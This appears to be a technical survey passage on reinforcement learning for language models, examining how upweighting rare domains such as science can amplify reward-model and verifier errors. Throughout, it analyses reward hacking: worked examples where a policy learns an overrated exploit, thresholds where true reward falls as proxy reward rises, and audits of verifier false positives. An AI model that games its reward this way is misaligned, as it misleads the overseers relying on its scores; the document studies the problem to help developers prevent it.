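# Upweighting underrepresented domains where reward models are least reliable

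## Reward models, verifiers and domain weights: the background

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model that has already been trained on a large body of text. The model answers a prompt, software scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Software does the scoring because a run produces millions of answers, too many for people to read. The scorer is either a reward model, which has learned from human judgements, or a verifier, which is a program that checks answers. The prompts usually come from several domains, such as mathematics, programming and science, and some domains supply far more of them than others. Developers often compensate by giving the scarce domains more weight. But if the scores are least reliable in those domains, the extra weight increases the influence of the least reliable scores on the model.

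The *policy* is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It starts identical to a *reference policy*. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximizes, and the *true reward* is the quality the developer wants, which nobody can compute at scale. *Reward hacking* happens when the policy raises the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

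### One training run

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GURU, a public set of about 92,000 training problems from six domains. It is a convenient running example because most of its problems are in mathematics.

| Domain | Problems | Share | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54,400 | 59% | Rules that match the final answer |
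| Code | 18,100 | 20% | Running the program on tests |
| Logic | 6,300 | 7% | Rules |
| Tables | 6,100 | 7% | Rules |
| Simulation | 3,700 | 4% | Rules |
| Science | 3,600 | 4% | A small language model |

Simulation here means predicting a program's output, or its input, without running it. A domain's share of the prompts is its *prompt coverage*. A random batch of 100 prompts contains about 59 from mathematics and 4 from science. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response receives a reward. The training algorithm then makes the responses that did well more probable and the others less probable, and the updated policy responds to the next batch. Training on all six domains changes the same parameters, so mathematics largely determines how they change.

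### Where the scores come from

A *reward model* learns from comparisons. Annotators, human or AI, see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one, and the developer fits a model whose scores explain the picks. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in statistical terms:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

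Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons. The model is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert (2025) describes in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

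The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged, and a score of 3 in chemistry may not mean the same thing as a score of 3 in poetry. The loss is an average over comparisons, so a domain with 1% of the comparisons has about 1% of the influence on the fit.

A *verifier* marks a response right or wrong, typically with a reward of 1 or 0. Rule-based verifiers extract the final answer and match it against a reference answer. Execution-based verifiers run the response, for instance a program against a suite of tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge whether the response agrees with the reference. GURU uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model-based verifier for science. Both the verifier and the science problems come from *General-Reasoner* (2025), which built the verifier because rule-based verifiers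 handle poorly the variety of answers outside mathematics, such as short phrases and structured expressions.

Large training runs mix these sources too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a single reinforcement learning stage for reasoning, agent tasks and general alignment. Reasoning and agent tasks get rule-based rewards, while a reward model scores general tasks by writing an evaluation against a prompt-specific rubric. One policy therefore learns from signals of quite different quality.

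### From scores to updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, now a standard algorithm for this kind of training. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, and each response gets an *advantage*, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight responses to a science question are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right response an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. The update changes the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far any one update can go. Some later versions of the method, including the one used for DeepSeek-V3.2, subtract the mean but don't divide by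 the standard deviation.

The other standard ingredient is the *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the reference policy. In its general form, training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and KL the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. The strength β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. This objective has an exact optimum, which Liu and colleagues also give: the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 7.4, whether or not the response deserved the point. The penalty exists largely because reward models are imperfect and a policy that wanders far can exploit their weak spots. Developers do not always apply it evenly. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers found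 that domains benefit from different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better.

### False positives, false negatives and J

A *false positive* is a wrong response that the verifier rewards. A *false negative* is a right response that it rejects. Suppose the science verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones. A right response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap, 0.7, is what the policy has to learn from, and it equals

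J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

Statisticians call J Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, derives how J affects the training signal in GRPO. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.1 that every response gets, right or wrong, and leaves the true signal multiplied by J. This is exact when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation; dividing adds a further factor. A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a useless one has J = 0. When J is negative, wrong responses earn more than right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed in an idealized model of GRPO that the sign of J determines whether the policy improves, drifts or gets worse, while its size mostly affects how fast this happens.

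All of this assumes that errors are random, with one fixed probability for wrong responses and one for right responses. But many real errors depend on a feature of the response, such as its format or opening phrase. An error is *exploitable* if such a feature earns false positives and the policy can produce it often enough to learn it. J doesn't measure whether errors are exploitable. A verifier that rejects 30% of right answers and one that accepts 30% of wrong ones both have J = 0.7, but only the second gives the policy false positives to exploit.

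### Four things called sparse data

Discussions of rare domains tend to run together several kinds of scarcity, with different consequences.

When a domain has few prompts, the policy gets little practice in it, but the scarcity alone doesn't indicate how good the reward is. Simulation and science are almost equally rare in GURU, yet simulation has strict answer matching while science has a verifier that Cheng and colleagues describe as noisier. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) likewise has purpose-built checkers for its 29 kinds of logic puzzle, even though they total about 12,000 tasks, half the size of its programming set.

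A domain can still become rare because its rewards are hard to trust. GURU began with 232,000 science problems, and the last filter cut them from 31,700 to 3,600. That filter was so strict partly because Cheng and colleagues distrusted the science data and verifier, so they kept only problems on which a strong model beat a weak one by a wide margin. Simulation also shrank, from 227,000 problems to 3,700, but not because of such distrust.

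A reward model may have been trained on very few comparisons from an underrepresented domain. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) attributes misgeneralization to this combination of limited feedback and a flexible function fitted to it: the model assigns inaccurate rewards to inputs unlike those in its training data. Verifiers have a similar problem, because their error rates are unknown without enough audited verdicts. *Reward-data coverage* here means how well the comparisons or audited verdicts represent the domain's prompts and the kinds of response the policy gives to them.

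**A reward model can have few examples of what the policy now writes**, even in a domain with plenty of labels, because the policy keeps changing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described this problem and a remedy, which was to keep collecting labels on fresh responses and retrain the reward model 19 more times during the run. This mattered for summarization but not for simpler tasks of style. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the statistical reason. When no setting of the reward model matches human preferences everywhere, fitting it finds the best compromise for the responses in the training data, and that compromise is no longer the best once the policy writes something else. Even unlimited labels on the old kind of response would not fix this. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), a preference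 model trained on other models' responses agreed with human assessors on only 56% of pairs from the target model, hardly better than guessing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that reward models are typically inaccurate away from their training data, which is where optimization takes the policy.

On a hard prompt, all G responses in a group may be wrong. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. The same happens when every response is right. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the responses are all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 66% at p = 0.05 and G = 8. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts the average at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics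 problems with recorded solve rates. Such groups are therefore common even in mathematics, the best-supplied domain. If p is zero, more attempts do not help, because training can only amplify responses that the policy sometimes gives.

A single false positive also has the most effect on hard prompts. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that response gets an advantage of 2.65, with no right response in the group to offset it. A right response in an evenly split group gets 1. The advantage is inflated because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This division acts as a hidden weight on difficulty, and Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math it raises the share of the learning signal going to very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. The original form of GRPO therefore favours these prompts even before anyone chooses a domain weight.

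### Where weight can enter

A *domain weight* is a factor that multiplies a domain's sampling rate, loss or reward. *Upweighting* means increasing that factor for rare or weak domains. In GURU, science would need a weight of about 15 to match the influence of mathematics.

The simplest way to apply a domain weight is through sampling. For their controlled experiments, Cheng and colleagues drew 3,000 problems from each domain, which raises science from 4% of the mixture to 17%. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), which builds on GURU, caps the number of problems per domain. It also takes its science problems from a different source so that rule matching can replace the model-based verifier, which changes the reward itself rather than its weight. Sampling a domain more heavily produces new responses each time, so the policy has more chances to find a correct method but also more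 chances to produce a false positive.

A domain's weight can instead multiply its loss or its reward during policy training, leaving the data mixture unchanged. The two have different effects. If every reward in a group is multiplied by 15, the numerator and denominator of GRPO's advantage both grow 15-fold, so the weight cancels. DISCO, the method in *DISCO Balances the Scales* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2025), therefore drops the division when it scales up rewards from rare domains. A weight on the reward also makes the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward in that domain, because β stays the same, whereas a weight on the whole loss scales both.

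The last place to apply the weight is the reward model's loss. Giving a rare domain's comparisons extra weight there affects how accurate the score is, rather than how strongly the policy is trained to raise it. This might reduce the reward model's errors in that domain, but it might also make the model memorize a few noisy labels. Overfitting is already a concern, and developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid it. A fixed rule-based verifier has no training loss to reweight.

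### The claim as a chain

The worry about upweighting is really five claims in a row:

1. Domains with few prompts also have thin reward data.
2. Reward errors are larger in those domains.
3. The policy can exploit the errors.
4. More weight makes the policy exploit them sooner, or further.
5. The damage exceeds what the domain gains from the weight.

The claim can fail at any link. The first link fails for GURU's simulation problems, because grading them by exact match against a known output needs no preference labels. The third would fail if a science verifier's only fault were rejecting correct answers in odd formats. Upweighting would then waste effort, but there would be no false reward for the policy to exploit. The fourth fails if the policy finds the exploit just as quickly at any weight, or if the extra practice teaches it to solve the problems correctly before it finds the exploit.

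The case for giving a domain extra weight depends on how much it needs its own prompts. Cheng and colleagues found that logic, simulation and table problems improved meaningfully only with training in the same domain, while science also gained from training on other domains. Science therefore has the weaker case for extra weight of the two rarest domains in GURU, and it also has the noisier verifier.

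## What theory predicts when a thinly covered domain gets more weight

Algebra gives a partial test of the fourth claim in the chain, that more weight makes the policy exploit reward errors sooner or further. The KL-regularized objective has an exact optimum, so one can insert a weight and work out how the optimum changes. Whether it changes at all depends on which terms the weight multiplies.

### Weighting the loss and weighting the reward

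For a mixture of domains, training maximizes

the sum over domains d of p_d × w_d × (average reward in d − β × KL in d)

where p_d is the domain's share of the prompts and w_d is its weight. Sampling a domain twice as often, relative to the others, has the same average effect as doubling its loss, because both double p_d × w_d.

Suppose for now that the domains share no parameters, so that training on science doesn't change the mathematics responses. Each bracket then has its own best policy, and multiplying the bracket by a positive number doesn't change which policy that is. In every domain, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β), whatever the weights. Under that policy, an exploit in the science verifier has the same probability at weight 15 as at weight 1.

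Real runs stop before the optimum, and there the weight does matter. Take the natural policy gradient, an idealized training method in which each response's log-probability changes at a rate set by its reward minus its KL cost. After training time t, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(s × r(x, y)), where s = (1 − e^(−wβt)) / β

The number s measures how far training has pushed toward high scores. It starts at 0 and approaches 1/β, and the weight affects only how quickly it gets there. Early in the run, s is close to w × t, so a weight of 3 has about the same effect as training for three times as many steps. Without a KL penalty, s stays equal to w × t and never levels off.

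Domains in a real network also share parameters, so a domain's weight affects how much its errors influence other domains. Suppose one parameter controls a habit in both mathematics and science, such as how confidently the policy ends an answer, and the two domains reward different settings of it. If both objectives curve equally sharply around their best settings, the compromise is the average of the two settings, weighted by p_d × w_d. With GURU's shares of 59% for mathematics and 4% for science, science contributes 6% of that average at equal weights and about half when its weight is raised to 15. If the science setting comes from a verifier error, the extra weight spreads that error to mathematics, whereas at low weight the more accurate mathematics rewards largely determine the shared setting.

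A weight on the reward alone is a stronger intervention. Since

w × r − β × KL = w × (r − (β/w) × KL)

the domain trains as if β were β/w, and the optimum becomes π_ref × exp(w × r / β). Now even a completed run with separate parameters depends on the weight. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum changes no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β), as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* A reward weight raises that limit to exp(wR/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.5, a weight of 3 takes it from 7.4 to 403.

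### What GRPO does to the weight

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a reward weight w. In the usual version, the KL penalty sits outside the advantage, so the effective β doesn't change and the weight does almost nothing. Some implementations instead subtract the KL cost from each response's reward before computing advantages. Dividing w × r_i − β × (KL cost) by w leaves r_i − (β/w) × (KL cost), so the overall scale still cancels, but the effective β is lower.

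| What the weight multiplies | Fully trained policy, separate parameters | Speed of training |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate or whole loss | Unchanged | w times faster |
| Reward only, no division by the standard deviation | As if β were β/w | w times faster at the start |
| Reward only, standard GRPO with a separate KL penalty | Unchanged | Unchanged |

DISCO stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, so that its domain weights take effect, but this also shrinks the updates on hard prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of GRPO's update on a prompt is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. If one response in eight is right, σ is 0.33 and σ² is 0.11. Dropping the division therefore cuts the update to about a third, and a domain weight of 3 only restores it to its original size.

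The cancellation can also apply to one part of a reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines language-model agents that earn a task reward plus a small bonus for predicting what they will observe next. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward doesn't vary, and the division scales the bonus up to full size regardless of its coefficient. In a rare domain where the policy seldom succeeds, a minor formatting bonus or a quirk of the scorer could similarly supply the whole training signal on prompts where no response is right.

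### A domain with three kinds of response

A small example shows what a reward weight does when it takes effect. Suppose β is 1 and the policy chooses among three kinds of response. Ordinary responses have probability 0.899 under the reference policy, and their true and proxy rewards are both 0. Good responses have probability 0.1, and both rewards are 1. Exploits have probability 0.001, a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 3. The optimum formula gives the trained policy at each weight.

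| Reward weight | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Mean true reward without the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 62.6% | 31.2% | 6.3% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 44.0% | 36.2% | 19.8% | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 18.2% | 73.6% | 2.39 | −0.55 | 0.69 |

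Tripling the weight raises the mean true reward from 0.23 to 0.69 without the exploit, but lowers it from 0.21 to −0.55 with it. The added weight amplifies whatever the proxy rewards, so whether it helps depends on the structure of the proxy's error.

True reward rises until the weight reaches about 1.5, then falls, dropping below its starting level at about 2.1 and turning negative at 2.3, while the proxy reward rises throughout. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold, and gives conditions under which true reward has at most one such point as optimization against the proxy gets stronger. A developer who tries a modest weight, sees real gains and then doubles it could cross the threshold while the proxy reward keeps rising.

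The threshold weight depends on how rare the exploit is under the reference model and how far it leads a good response on the proxy reward. After training, the odds between two responses equal their reference odds times exp(w × proxy lead / β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image-generating diffusion models, uses this ratio to trace reward hacking to pairs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Here the exploit is initially 100 times rarer than a good response and leads it by 2 points, so it overtakes at w = ln(100)/2, or about 2.3. Making the exploit another ten times rarer raises the threshold only to about 3.5. Rarity therefore gives weak protection, because the threshold grows with its logarithm, while doubling the proxy lead halves the threshold.

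A little more weight raises mean true reward if true and proxy reward have a positive covariance over the policy's current responses. With β = 1, this covariance equals the slope of mean true reward against the weight w. The two rewards correlate at 0.92 over the reference policy's responses, so the reward model looks very good there, but their covariance is negative at a weight of 3. An audit therefore has to use current responses to be informative. A sample of 100 reference responses would contain no exploit nine times in ten, but 100 responses from the policy trained at weight 1.5 would contain about six exploits.

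Other errors only shrink the reward, which is a reason to upweight. If a reward model gives good responses half the reward they deserve and makes no other mistake, doubling the weight restores exactly the policy that accurate rewards would have produced. The same holds for random verifier errors, which multiply the true signal by a factor J. If J is 0.7, a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, makes up for the loss. This correction works only while J is positive, because upweighting with a negative J teaches the wrong answers faster.

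The table also covers a weight on the whole loss, with s in place of w. With β = 1/3, every run would eventually reach s = 3 and a true reward of −0.55, but suppose training stops at t = 1.5. By then, an unweighted run has reached s = 1.18, with a true reward of 0.23, while a run with a loss weight of 3 has reached s = 2.33, with a true reward of −0.02. Early stopping protects the domain less when its loss is upweighted, because the run gets closer to s = 3 before training stops.

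### How thin reward data creates errors

The example takes the exploit as given, but thin data can produce overrated responses by chance. Suppose n annotators compare the same two responses and a developer estimates the reward gap with the Bradley-Terry model. Each comparison carries information P × (1 − P) about the gap, where P is the probability that the first response wins. This is the simplest case of the formula in Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Near an even preference P × (1 − P) is 1/4, and the standard error of the estimated gap is

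1 / √(n/4) = 2 / √n

The standard error of the estimated reward gap is 0.02 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.2 with 100. It grows when the preference is lopsided, because nearly certain outcomes carry little information. For a true gap of 2 points, it is about 3.1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

In practice, n is closer to the number of comparisons that bear on some feature of the responses, such as whether a chemistry answer lists its sources, because nobody labels one pair 100 times when training a reward model. If 100 comparisons each compare an answer that has a source list with an otherwise similar answer that doesn't, the reward model's estimate of how much the list adds to an answer's reward has a standard error of about 0.2. Comparisons from other domains can reduce this error if source lists have the same value there, but can bias the estimate if they don't.

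Policy training exponentiates errors in the reward, so a small error can have a large effect on the policy. An error of 0.2 moves the predicted preference between two equal responses from 50% to 55%, which would hardly show up in a test of the reward model's accuracy. But with β at 0.1, overestimating a response's reward by 0.2 multiplies its odds by 7.4, while an overestimate of 0.02 multiplies them by 1.2. At a reward weight of 3, these factors become 403 and 1.8.

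If a domain's share of the comparisons matches its share of the prompts, the two effects multiply. A domain with a hundredth as much data as a well-supplied one has a standard error ten times as large, and a reward weight inversely proportional to its share is a hundred times as large. Their product, which enters the exponent, is then a thousand times as large. This calculation holds only where the first link of the chain does, so it doesn't apply to GURU's simulation problems.

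Selecting the top-scoring response inflates its score even when the reward model's errors average zero. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses, each scored with an independent, normally distributed error, and training or a final filter favours the one with the top score. The winner's expected error is 1.77 standard errors, which inflates its score by 0.035 in a domain with 10,000 comparisons and by 0.35 in one with 100. With 1,000 responses, the expected error rises to 3.24 standard errors. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses this procedure, known as best-of-N sampling, and proves that with normal errors the inflation keeps growing as N increases. The reward model scores the selected response above a fresh one with probability N/(N + 1), or 94% for N = 16, even though all the responses in this example are equally good.

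Independent errors like these inflate scores without teaching the policy much, because an error specific to one response to one prompt doesn't recur elsewhere. Errors attached to features do recur. If a reward model estimates the value of 16 worthless stylistic features from 100 comparisons each, about half of the estimates will be positive by chance. A policy that adopts every feature with a positive estimate and avoids the rest gains an expected 1.28 points of proxy reward, and no true reward. With 10,000 comparisons per feature, it gains 0.13. This does harm when such a feature makes responses slightly worse, or when the policy adopts it in place of a real improvement that earns less proxy reward.

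GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which adds a further distortion. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) splits each reward into a true part and noise, and shows that this division magnifies small noisy differences when scores are close together. Suppose the true rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise accounts for about 4% of the variance in scores if the reward errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, and 80% if it is 0.2. GRPO rescales the scores to the same spread in both cases, so the policy gets updates of similar size.

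In that paper's experiments, removing the division improved results where rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference in mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards. The gain is less clear for a mixture of domains. The noisier group's scores have a total standard deviation of 0.22, against 0.10 for the other group, so without the division the noisier group would move the policy about twice as strongly, and thin coverage would increase a domain's effective weight without anyone having set it.

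### Overrated and underrated responses

The 2/√n formula is an approximation for large n. With very few comparisons, the estimate is extreme as well as noisy. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) use this in *Sail into the Headwind* to prove that several popular training methods fail with a probability that more data doesn't reduce. They study methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In what they call Type I reward hacking, a poorly covered bad response looks good by chance, and the policy learns to give it. In Type II reward hacking, a poorly covered good response looks bad, and the policy unlearns it.

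The proofs use three-armed bandits, which are one-step choices among three options, here called A, B and C. The data consist of N comparisons. Each is between A and B with probability 1 − 1/N, and between A and C with probability 1/N, so C appears once on average, however large N is. The probability that C appears exactly once is at least 1/e, or about 37%.

For the overrated response, A has a true reward of 1 and C a true reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C still beats A in a single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. The probability that C appears once and wins is therefore at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 9.9%.

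The policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(θ), with each θ between 0 and 1. Let B be worth 0 as well, and let the policy start with equal probabilities. The best allowed policy sets θ to 1 for A and 0 for the others, and chooses A 58% of the time. Rashidinejad and Tian give DPO the correct θ for A and B, so it only has to learn θ for C. But C wins the one comparison that involves it, and a higher θ for C always makes that win more likely, so DPO raises it to the limit of 1. A and C then each have a probability of 42%, and the mean true reward is 0.42 instead of 0.58.

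Proposition 1 gives the general result that, in some problems of this kind with more than half of the data on the best options, the policy falls short of the best allowed policy by more than 0.15 with probability at least 9.9%. This holds for DPO and its relatives IPO and SimPO at every sample size of at least 2 and every strength of regularization. It also holds for χPO, a method designed to resist overoptimization, when β is at most 1/3.

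Changing only the rewards turns C into an underrated response, with C worth 1 and A and B worth 0. The policy starts at the best allowed setting, choosing C 58% of the time. There is again a 27% chance that C loses its only comparison. When it does, DPO lowers θ for C to 0, all three options become equally likely, and the mean true reward drops from 0.58 to 0.33. By Proposition 2, the loss exceeds 0.1 with probability at least 9.9%, as before, for any sample size of at least 3. The result covers DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO with an added imitation term at any β, and IPO and χPO when their regularization parameters are at most 1.

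Extra weight on the lone comparison would not change DPO's final answer, because no other term in the loss involves θ for C once the other two values are known. The weight would only get the policy to the wrong answer faster, just as a loss weight does for domains with separate parameters. For methods that add an opposing term, including POWER-DL, the remedy Rashidinejad and Tian propose, the weight would change the final answer too.

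New labels also correct overrated responses more readily than underrated ones. Once a policy has learned an overrated response, it writes it often, so new comparisons of the policy's output soon include that response and can correct its score. But if the policy has stopped writing an underrated response, new comparisons rarely include it. Giving extra weight to a rare domain where a few labels happen to be wrong can therefore erase an existing skill, which later labelling is slow to restore.

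### Coverage, and why a small divergence isn't enough

Reinforcement learning theory has a standard measure of how well a dataset supports a policy, the coverage or *concentrability* coefficient. In the form that Huang and colleagues use, it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

where μ is the distribution that produced the data. The coefficient equals 1 when the two distributions match and becomes large when the policy favours responses that the data rarely contain.

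If the data in the three-response example come from the reference policy, the policy the developer wants (weight 3 without the exploit) has a coefficient of 4.9. The policy that training produces at weight 3 with the exploit has a coefficient of 542. Training produces this hacked policy even though the data support the one the developer wants about a hundred times better.

Whether that matters for a guarantee depends on the algorithm. Pessimistic algorithms lower their estimate of a policy where the data are thin. For these, Huang and colleagues cite a bound on the shortfall against any competing policy, proportional to that policy's coefficient divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. Only that policy's coefficient enters the bound, so thinly covered bad responses don't loosen it when the competing policy is good. Theorists call this reliance on one policy's coverage single-policy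 concentrability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains that algorithms without pessimism generally need all-policy concentrability, which means the data must cover every policy that training might choose. In the example, those policies include one that always gives the exploit, which has a coefficient of 1,000.

A KL penalty differs from pessimism because it keeps the policy close to the reference policy regardless of where the reward data are. If the comparisons came from other models, a policy that stays close to the reference may still produce responses the reward data never covered. Rashidinejad and Tian give a bandit example in which the policy starts at the best allowed setting and one stray comparison lowers its mean true reward from 0.84 to 0.67, although the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the reference is only 0.10.

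Even when the data come from the reference policy, the KL penalty for making a response common increases only slowly with how rare the response was under that policy. Suppose training raises one exploit to a probability of 10% and shrinks everything else in proportion. If the exploit started at one in a thousand, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the coverage coefficient is 11. If it started at one in a million, the KL divergence is 1.06 and the coefficient is about 10,000. Between the two cases, the coefficient grows roughly a thousandfold, while the divergence slightly less than triples.

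Averaging over domains hides the change further. When the exploit exists only in a domain with 4% of the prompts, a divergence of 1.06 there adds 0.04 to the average, so a developer who monitors only the overall KL divergence could easily miss it. Adjusting β everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that a lower β can fix too little optimization in one place while causing too much in another. A reward weight on a domain lowers the effective β for every prompt in it, including those with the worst scores.

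### How accurate a reward model would have to be

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) defines a data distribution as *safe* if every reward model with an average error below some ε on those data leads to a policy with regret below some limit L. Regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst, and the error is measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards.

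Some results are reassuring. If the data give every response some probability, they are safe as long as the error ε is small enough. With a regularizer such as the KL penalty, a small enough error also guarantees that training improves on the reference policy, provided there was room to improve.

The required accuracy is the trouble. For a single prompt with a one-step choice, the sufficient condition comes to

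ε < L × (share of the least covered response) / √2

and the paper proves that its general bound is tight up to a factor of √2. If the rarest response makes up 0.1% of the data and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, the average error must stay below 0.00007. The proxy in the three-response example has an average error of 0.002, which few developers would worry about. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for that proxy gives the exploit every time and has a regret of 1. If the domain supplies only 1% of the reward model's data, the exploit adds just 0.00002 to the average error over all domains.

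The general negative result follows the same logic. If a bad policy uses only responses that together make up less than ε of the data, a reward model can badly overrate those responses and still have a low average error. The paper's example is a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests, but whose reward model was trained on almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model can overrate that style with almost no increase in training error. More labels may not fix this, because there may be very many such styles. If at least 1/ε policies are bad and no two of them share a response, then under any data distribution at least one of them has a share of ε or less, so no distribution is safe.

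Theorem 6.1 extends the result to the standard procedure, with Bradley-Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. It assumes that every prompt has some bad response that the reference policy is very unlikely to give. Under that assumption, comparisons between responses from the reference policy are unsafe for any distribution of prompts. Giving a thin domain more prompts in the reward model's training data therefore can't restore the guarantee on its own, because the data would still lack coverage of responses to each prompt. The extra labels would have to include responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

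All of this is worst-case analysis, in which one badly wrong reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if no training procedure would produce that model. The paper's summary says that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and leaves open how far these failures explain the errors that developers see. A neural reward model doesn't learn the value of each response separately. It might use what it learned from thousands of ordinary examples to recognize the harmful content behind the emoji, or it might give the strange text a high score for no good reason. The theorems don't establish which is more likely. The bandit results don't give a failure rate for language models either, because the 9.9% comes from a problem built so that one comparison decides the outcome.

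The policy also has to find an exploit before it can learn it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward in a class of policies from the gap that a particular algorithm encounters, which depends on its search procedure and budget. The optimum formula does not account for this search, since it raises the probability of every overrated response, including those the policy would never write during training. Sampling weights affect the search directly. With 100 prompts from the domain and eight responses to each, an exploit that occurs once in a thousand responses has a 55% chance of appearing at least once. Tripling the domain's sampling rate raises that chance to 91%. Tripling the loss weight leaves it at 55% while the policy is still close to the reference, but the policy learns more from the exploit if it appears.

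## Measurements of where reward models and verifiers err

The theory takes each domain's reward errors as given. To measure them, researchers collect a fixed set of responses, get a trusted judgement of each, and count how often the reward model or verifier disagrees. These audits test the argument's first two claims, that domains with few prompts also have little reward data and that their rewards are less accurate. Many audits also separate false negatives, which withhold reward from good responses, from false positives, which reward bad ones. The policy can exploit only false positives.

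### Rule-based verifiers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) audited three widely used rule-based verifiers on four collections of mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard for correctness. GPT-4o saw the reference answers and agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples. They then repeated the audit on the *General-Reasoner* question set, which also supplied GURU's science problems. The table shows the share of correct answers that each verifier accepted when one strong reasoning model wrote the responses.

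| Verifier | Mathematics, average of four sets | Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four for the verifiers | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 93% | 88% | 47% |

In both science and mathematics, at least 98% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct. Their errors therefore mostly withhold reward from correct answers. A typical error is rejecting a geometry answer of 45° when the reference answer is π/4.

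The loss of signal is still large. Assuming half of the policy's responses are right, the Hugging Face verifier accepts about 1% of wrong science answers, which gives a J of about 0.46, compared with 0.92 in mathematics. Doubling the weight on science would make up the difference if the rejections were random, but they depend on the form of the answer. Correct answers may receive full reward when they are short numbers but almost none when they are phrases. The extra weight would then go mainly to the science questions that are easiest to check.

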